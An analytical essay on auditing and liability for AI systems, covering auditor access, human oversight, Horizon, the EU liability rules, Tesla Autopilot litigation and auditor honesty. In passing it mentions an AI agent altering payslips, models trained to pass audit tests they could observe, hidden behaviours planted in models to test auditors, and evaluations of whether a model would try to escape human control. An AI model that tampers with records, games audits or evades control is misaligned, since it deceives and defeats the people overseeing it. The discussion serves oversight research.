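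A valid proof does not show that the model is fair, accurate or lawful. If the loan model discriminates by race, the bank can still produce a valid proof that it applied the same model to every applicant. The proof also cannot show that the applicant's stated income was true, or explain why the model refused the loan. The bank could also run a second model for favoured customers and never publish commitments for those decisions, so someone still has to compare the proofs with a complete list of loans.

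The agent is harder to cover because the bank would have to record every email and web page the agent used, and any random element, as inputs to the proof. If the bank later lost the key or refused to open a commitment, the regulator would know that something was wrong but not what. A law could treat this like other missing evidence and let the court presume that it would have counted against the bank.

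### Keeping secrets from leaking

Companies have good reasons to limit an examiner's access. A stolen model can cost its developer a lot of money, and criminals could use it without any safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that precautions could make the risk of a leak comparable to the one companies already accept from their own employees, who often move to competitors.

As a technical precaution, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tests remotely, without copying the parameters. It might also give them a mock model to write their tests on, and then run those tests on the real one. This still needs care, because the results of some calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for resolving disputes when a company objects to a particular request.

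Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can make them liable for leaks, as financial auditors often are. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

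Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold information. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought reserving this right defeated the purpose, and the law professor Lilian Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

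This objection is fair if the company decides what the public may see, but much weaker if a regulator reads the full report and makes that decision. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would get complete reports, and everyone else would get summaries or redacted versions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

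### How quickly findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. When the developer gives the agent a new model, the bank's 3,000 clean tests apply to a system no longer in use, and the count for the new system restarts at zero. If the developer did this every two weeks, a three-week audit would be out of date before it was finished.

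Some evidence stays valid longer than other evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing its decisions after events such as a release or an accident, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously. Auditors cannot interview staff again after every update, although a computer can repeat 3,000 tests overnight.

An audit report could include a commitment to the version the auditors examined. If the bank also had to publish a commitment to the version it was running, anyone could see when the two no longer matched. Both commitments would need to cover the agent's instructions, tools and permissions as well as its model.

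Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as important. If every change cancelled the certificate, the bank might delay a security fix to avoid paying for another audit. But if only large changes counted, small ones could add up over a year until the bank was running an agent that no auditor had examined.

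## Who answers for harm, and how fault is proved

Some faults will get past every examiner, and others will appear after a certificate has lapsed. When a fault injures someone, a court or regulator has to decide who is responsible, and somebody has to prove what went wrong. Both problems predate machine learning. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Its maker had reused software from earlier models but left out the hardware locks that had made those models safe. When hospitals first reported injuries, the company replied that the machine could not have caused them.

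### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to explain why nobody may accept responsibility when a computer system causes harm. She described four barriers: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied these barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

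The problem of many hands is that the person nearest to an accident is often not the one whose decision led to it. A technician pressed the key on the Therac-25, but other people wrote its code and decided to omit the hardware interlocks. Machine learning involves even more people, because a developer may build on a model that another company trained with a third company's data. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge.

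Calling an error a "bug" makes it sound like a natural hazard of what Nissenbaum called "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". But which errors count as unavoidable changes over time, since better debugging tools can make it negligent to miss an error that was once put down to bad luck. The excuse that an error was unavoidable is more plausible for machine learning, because some errors really are statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate, as its developers promised. Whenever it misses a tumour, the developers can say that the miss falls within the expected 6% error rate.

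The same figure makes it easier to blame the computer. If the error rate seems to be a property of the system, people can easily forget that someone chose the data, set the threshold for a warning and decided that 94% was enough. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a part in the death but had no intentions.

Ownership without liability is the practice of claiming every right over software while refusing responsibility for what it does. Software companies used to disclaim liability in the licence inside the box, and now they do it in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, or blame users for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear.

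### One missed melanoma

Suppose a clinic uses the cautious melanoma program described earlier, which finds 18 of 20 melanomas. Both patients it misses have dark skin, and one patient's cancer spreads before a doctor finds it. Five parties had some part in the harm to that patient.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Few of its photographs showed dark skin | Collect more, or warn its customers |
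| Model developer | How its general image model did on broad tests, but not that anyone would use it to look for cancer | Publish the model's limits or forbid medical use |
| Adapter, which turned the model into a skin app | The app's overall accuracy, but not its accuracy by skin colour | Test by skin colour before selling the app |
| Clinic | Who its patients were | Ask for results on patients like its own |
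| Nurse who used the app | What the mole looked like, and that the app had rated it harmless | Refer the patient to a dermatologist anyway |

The supplier knew about the photographs and the clinic knew about the patients, but nobody knew about both. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no single party knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably, so rules based on risk management are arguably unsuitable for these supply chains.

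This conclusion seems too strong for the missed melanoma. The adapter did not know how its app performed on dark skin, but it could have found out by testing it on a few hundred photographs, without learning who had supplied the original data. A forum should ask what each party knew and how easily it could have found out more, because otherwise a company could protect itself by not investigating.

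*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why warnings don't reach companies further down a supply chain. A company may keep a risk confidential or not realise that it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By this standard, the adapter would bear much of the responsibility in the melanoma case, since it designed the app, controlled its release and could have run the missing test. But the four factors can conflict. The data supplier contributed a great deal to the error but had no control over how anyone used its photographs, and the paper's principle doesn't settle how much weight a court should give each factor.

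Contracts can also shift responsibility away from the party best able to bear it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large AI providers offer customers take-it-or-leave-it terms, keep the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for its results. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, they warned that a customer who put a general system to a risky new use could become legally responsible for training and testing that only the original developer controlled. Article 25 of the final act keeps this rule but requires the original provider to supply information and reasonable technical access. A provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

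An investigator might first have to identify the parties involved. Cobbe and colleagues note that a supply chain can change each time someone uses an application, because the result of one step may determine which company's service handles the next. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that researchers had still documented relatively little about how the organisations in these chains are connected.

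### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that investigators could identify everyone involved and still find nobody to blame. Matthias reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns while it operates can change its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Blaming them would then be unjust, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

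One reply is that someone always chose to deploy the machine. The adapter could not predict which patients its app would fail, but it could predict that the app would fail some, and it could have measured how many. Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable even though the keeper cannot know in advance whom it will bite. A company that cannot predict what its product will do has reason to test it more or release it later. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people choose rather than on the technology.

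This reply defeats Matthias's argument in most present cases, but it doesn't always lead to the right person. The clinic chose to deploy the app, but it relied on figures from the adapter. Each party may also have taken a risk that was reasonable on its own. If five companies each accept an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is nearly 5%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted for the whole product. An anonymous user who downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and runs it has certainly made a choice, but forums may be unable to find that person.

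Harm will also sometimes occur even though everyone behaved well. A thoroughly tested program that detects skin cancer better than most dermatologists will still miss some cases. Nobody deserves blame for those misses, just as nobody deserves blame when a careful doctor makes an understandable mistake.

Lawmakers can decide in advance who must answer for a harm, even when no one is to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for the parties best placed to prevent harm, so that victims do not bear the losses themselves. Lawmakers have to choose the responsible party carefully, though, and many laws and companies choose the person operating the system.

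### The overseer as the person who answers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its results and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) argues that the two articles make sense only together, and notes that some readers think Article 14 concerns developers alone. To stop a system, an overseer needs both a control that stops it and the employer's permission to use that control.

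Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator who had little control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during computer control and had supervised its safety drivers poorly. The driver was at fault, but so was an arrangement that relied on one person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

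In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score before predicting how criminal defendants would behave made worse predictions than the score alone, and they could not judge the score's accuracy.

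*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, offers more encouraging evidence. It studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in a US county with the help of a risk score. When a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had experience and could read information about the family that was not in the score, while the participants in Green and Chen's experiment were online volunteers with only a short description of each defendant. Green's conclusion therefore applies best to overseers who know only what is in the machine's output.

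The errors an overseer can catch also depend on which cases they review. The melanoma program flags 318 of 10,000 people. A doctor who reviews only those can correct the 300 false alarms but cannot find the two cancers the program missed. To find them, the doctor would have to examine the other 9,682 people, which would take more than 320 hours at two minutes each, and people are bad at staying alert for something that appears once in 4,841 patients. The clinic could truthfully say that a doctor reviews every warning, but that review would not have helped the patient whose cancer spread.

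*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective human oversight. To monitor a system, overseers need the right information and must be able to notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. The nurse in the clinic might meet almost none of these conditions. The app displays "harmless" without saying how uncertain the result is or that it performs worse on dark skin. The nurse has a minute per patient and a manager who counts unnecessary referrals, and the nearest dermatologist has an eight-month waiting list.

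Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single results from oversight of a system over time. A nurse could not learn from one patient that the app fails on dark skin, but a safety officer who compared a year of missed cancers by skin colour might notice it quickly. Some of the most useful overseers therefore see results only after they take effect. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. These exercises described oversight but did not measure whether it prevented harm.

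An employer can measure that by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. If the nurse caught only one planted error in ten, the clinic could not honestly claim that human review made the app safe. The employer would need to repeat the test because skills fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

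Overseers have a real role when they have information the system lacks, enough time to use it, and the power to change the result without being punished, and when somebody checks how many errors they catch. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that responsibility has to be traceable, meaning that records must show who could have intervened and when. An organisation that has not provided these conditions should itself answer for the failure, because it designed a job that nobody could do.

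### When courts presume that the computer is right

Knowing who should answer for harm is of little use to a victim who cannot prove what happened. Some public bodies have made this worse by requiring people to prove that a computer was wrong about them. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. Constantino recounts that recipients had to show they had not been overpaid, and were issued a debt if they couldn't. The method was simple and often wrong because it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. A federal court found the scheme unlawful in 2019.

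Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 post office operators and staff of theft, fraud or false accounting. The evidence came largely from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these people. Horizon had faults that could show a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, advised that it was impractical. Courts then fell back on a presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants could in principle supply that evidence, but in the Horizon cases it was in Fujitsu's error records and the Post Office's files. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey,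 asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's faults before her trial. In 2010 a jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Another problem with the presumption, familiar from audits, is that many findings are false when real breaches are rare. Suppose employees steal from 20 of 10,000 branches in one year, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in another 20. A witness could honestly call the system very reliable because it works properly in 99.8% of branches, even though half of all the shortfalls are false.

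The faults came to light only through a civil case brought by 555 claimants. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Horizon contained errors capable of causing false shortfalls, and that its early version was not remotely robust. The Post Office had already agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024. In July 2025 a public inquiry published the first volume of its report, on the scandal's human impact and compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

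In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Restoring the old rule could force prosecutors to prove the reliability of every breathalyser and phone they rely on. Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known errors and how those errors are managed. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if this disclosure raised doubts. This would probably have helped Misra if the Post Office had disclosed the records honestly.

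### Europe's opposite presumption

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, helps the injured person instead. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the melanoma patient sued the adapter, the case might proceed as follows:

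1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and a published study in which similar apps did badly on dark skin.
2. The court orders the adapter to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the adapter does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also does so if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
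4. If the adapter complies but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.
5. The adapter can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

However complex the app is, the patient therefore still has to show that a defect is likely, and the directive does not say how likely. Requiring only likelihood could make claims much easier in countries whose courts normally require something close to certainty. It may change little in Ireland, where claimants ordinarily need to show only that their account is more likely than not. The directive also does not settle how many cancers an app may miss before it is defective. The app's failures on dark skin would give the patient a better case than its overall record of 18 out of 20.

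The directive also deals with two of Nissenbaum's barriers. The patient can sue the adapter as manufacturer and, if the underlying model was defective, its developer as the maker of a component. Each is liable for the whole loss, so the patient does not have to work out their shares. Neither can avoid liability through a contractual disclaimer. The patient may well be unable to sue the data supplier under the directive, because it does not count information as a product, and a claim against the clinic would depend on ordinary negligence law.

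If the adapter never tested how well its app works on different skin colours, it has no result to disclose. The directive partly closes this loophole, because when other legislation requires a product to keep a log, a missing log counts as a breach of safety rules. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but its duties for AI in medical devices do not start until August 2028.

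The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. It does not by itself cover discrimination or purely financial loss, which are the main dangers of the bank's loan model and agent. An applicant who suspects racial discrimination can instead use EU equality law, which requires the lender to disprove it once the applicant has established facts that suggest it. But a customer whom the bank wrongly accuses of fraud after its agent altered a payslip would have to rely on national law, and might find it as hard to prove the truth as Britain's postmasters did.

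In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. It would have helped people bring claims based on a company's fault, including claims for discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

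### Evidence in the defendant's hands

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what a claimant faces when the defendant controls the evidence. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

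Within minutes of a fatal crash, a Tesla sent a record of it to the company's servers, and the car's own copy was then marked for deletion. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (*Washington Post*, 2025) reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the data. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, and it turned out that Tesla had had the data all along. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

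American courts can already order extensive disclosure, but a court could not easily penalise Tesla for withholding a record that everyone believed was lost. Europe's presumption has the same weakness, since a judge has to know or suspect that evidence exists before drawing a conclusion from its absence. An independent list of what each car had uploaded, even one that left out the data itself, would have exposed the contradiction much sooner.

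Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The verdict divided blame more carefully than in the Uber case, because it held the driver mainly at fault without excusing the company that had designed and advertised the driver's role. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about four times the $60 million settlement it had turned down (Electrek, 2026).

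Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in Tesla's support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost with a similar argument about radios, but a different court decided that case under maritime law, and the outcome of Tesla's appeal may also depend on the size of the punitive damages.

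Few such cases reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The settlement, whose terms are confidential, may have given the family a fair sum, but it meant Tesla did not have to explain to a jury why the car failed to stop.

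## Whether auditors tell the truth

A trial can expose what a company knew, but only after someone has been hurt, whereas an audit can expose a problem before it does any harm. But a regulator who relies on an auditor's report needs some reason to believe it.

Suppose the bank hires a firm to check whether its agent alters payslips. The detection rate, *d*, is now the chance that the auditor finds a breach (*k*) multiplied by the chance that it reports what it found (*h*), or d = k × h. Better access and tests raise k. But an auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports half of them gives the regulator a detection rate of 40%, the same as an honest auditor who finds only 40% of breaches.

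### The auditor's conflict of interest

The bank chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who reports a breach may lose that business, while one who keeps quiet suffers only if somebody finds out. Let R be the profit the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, r the chance that somebody rechecks the work and exposes a false report, and L what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money tells the truth if:

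r·L > R

If honesty would cost the auditor $1 million and somebody rechecks one report in 50, the loss from being caught lying has to exceed $50 million, which would bankrupt most small firms. If somebody rechecks one report in five, the loss only has to exceed $5 million. A reformer can also reduce what honesty costs the auditor by having someone other than the bank choose and pay the auditor.

The most famous failure of this kind is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Most auditors also care about their reputation and their conscience, so we need evidence to judge how large the problem is.

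### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant hires and pays. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

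Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

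- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

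The engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. For airborne particles, the misreporting showed in how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Particle readings just inside the limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

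Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but according to the backchecks, 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut this by about 80%. These figures imply that auditors reported about 35% of breaches under the old system and 88% under the new one, assuming that they never reported a compliant reading as a breach and that true pollution was similar in both groups at the time.

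Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behavior where a bad report was likely to have consequences, which supports premise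 1.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors would pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and backchecks alone would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They put the cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

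### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest can easily arise in AI auditing, because it comes from who hires and pays the auditor rather than from anything about pollution. A regulator could also look for the same warning sign, an unusually low price. If a limited audit of a frontier developer costs at least $300,000, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, an auditor who offers one for $50,000 is probably skipping some of the work.

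Backchecks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second team could check some AI findings in a similar way, for example by repeating the 3,000 payslip tests on a saved copy of the agent, or by comparing the bank's logs with the auditor's description of them.

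No instrument measures whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for this, and that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. If two evaluators disagreed, the regulator could not tell whether one of them was dishonest or they had judged the evidence differently. Paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other would write.

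One alternative is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that recommends this kind of test, and AI researchers already train hidden behaviours into models to see whether auditors can find them. A regulator could include such a model in an auditor's ordinary work. This would measure k and h together. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and an auditor who recognised the test would have a strong incentive to report honestly on that occasion.

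Gujarat's regulator also had much more power than most AI regulators. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. California's fines are tiny for a frontier developer, so a truthful report might change a developer's conduct much less than a plant's.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial algorithms for bias. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have the software independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor cannot have helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer, but the employer or the software's vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

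For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how well this worked by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its software is exempt, or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

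Almost all of the published audits reported good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, and nearly all of the published ratios were above that. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have avoided publishing them by dropping the software or deciding that the law did not apply to them. Unlike in Gujarat, nobody rechecked the figures, so we cannot tell from the published audits which happened.

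In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one. If all of these were real, the department had detected about 6% of the breaches. It had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, partly because calls to the city's complaint line often went astray. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the department.

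The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Making auditors more honest would have changed little in New York, because most employers published no audit. A public register of employers that use such software would help more, since inspectors could see which audits were missing.

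### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem because the European Commission designates the companies that the act covers. These are online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The act restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the company, bans fees that depend on the result, and stops a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. A company whose audit opinion is not fully positive has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so.

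Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, which the companies published in late 2024. Auditors had to judge whether companies met vague duties, such as reducing "systemic risks", and the audit rules require each company to supply the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, since their opinion might have contradicted the regulator's, but it left out the duties that readers most wanted assessed.

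The Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering the social network X to pay €120 million for deceptive verification badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared, so the audits did not uncover the case. The audits may have led companies to fix other problems before the Commission noticed them, but nobody has measured this the way the Gujarat researchers measured emissions.

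### How often financial auditors fall short

Financial auditing has had much longer than AI auditing to deal with its conflicts of interest. After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board reviews a sample of each firm's audits and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing these companies. A levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

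In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so these rates don't represent auditing as a whole, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Even so, many of these audits fell short despite two decades of inspection, detailed standards and large numbers of trained staff. AI auditing lacks such standards and staff, so AI auditors will probably do worse at first.

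Inspectors can face conflicts too. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Staff at the firm used this and later leaks to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The backchecks in Gujarat also depended on secrecy, and would have shown little if auditors had known which plants the engineers would visit.

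### Findings that companies can ignore

An honest and competent audit can still achieve nothing if the company doesn't have to act on it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that provide false assurance and let a company take credit without doing the work. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated privacy to obtain an outside assessment. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, and one suggested that Google had complied perfectly in a period when courts had ruled against it over its services.

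In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from outside lawyers. Their final report, in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights", so the auditors were hardly lenient. But Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would not make every change they called for, and nobody could force it to. The German Marshall Fund still sees a risk of audit-washing here, since a company can gain credit for commissioning a critical report even if it largely ignores the findings.

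Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for the same pattern in frontier AI. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), they collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, and the team classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

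For 154 of the 179 (86%), there was no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

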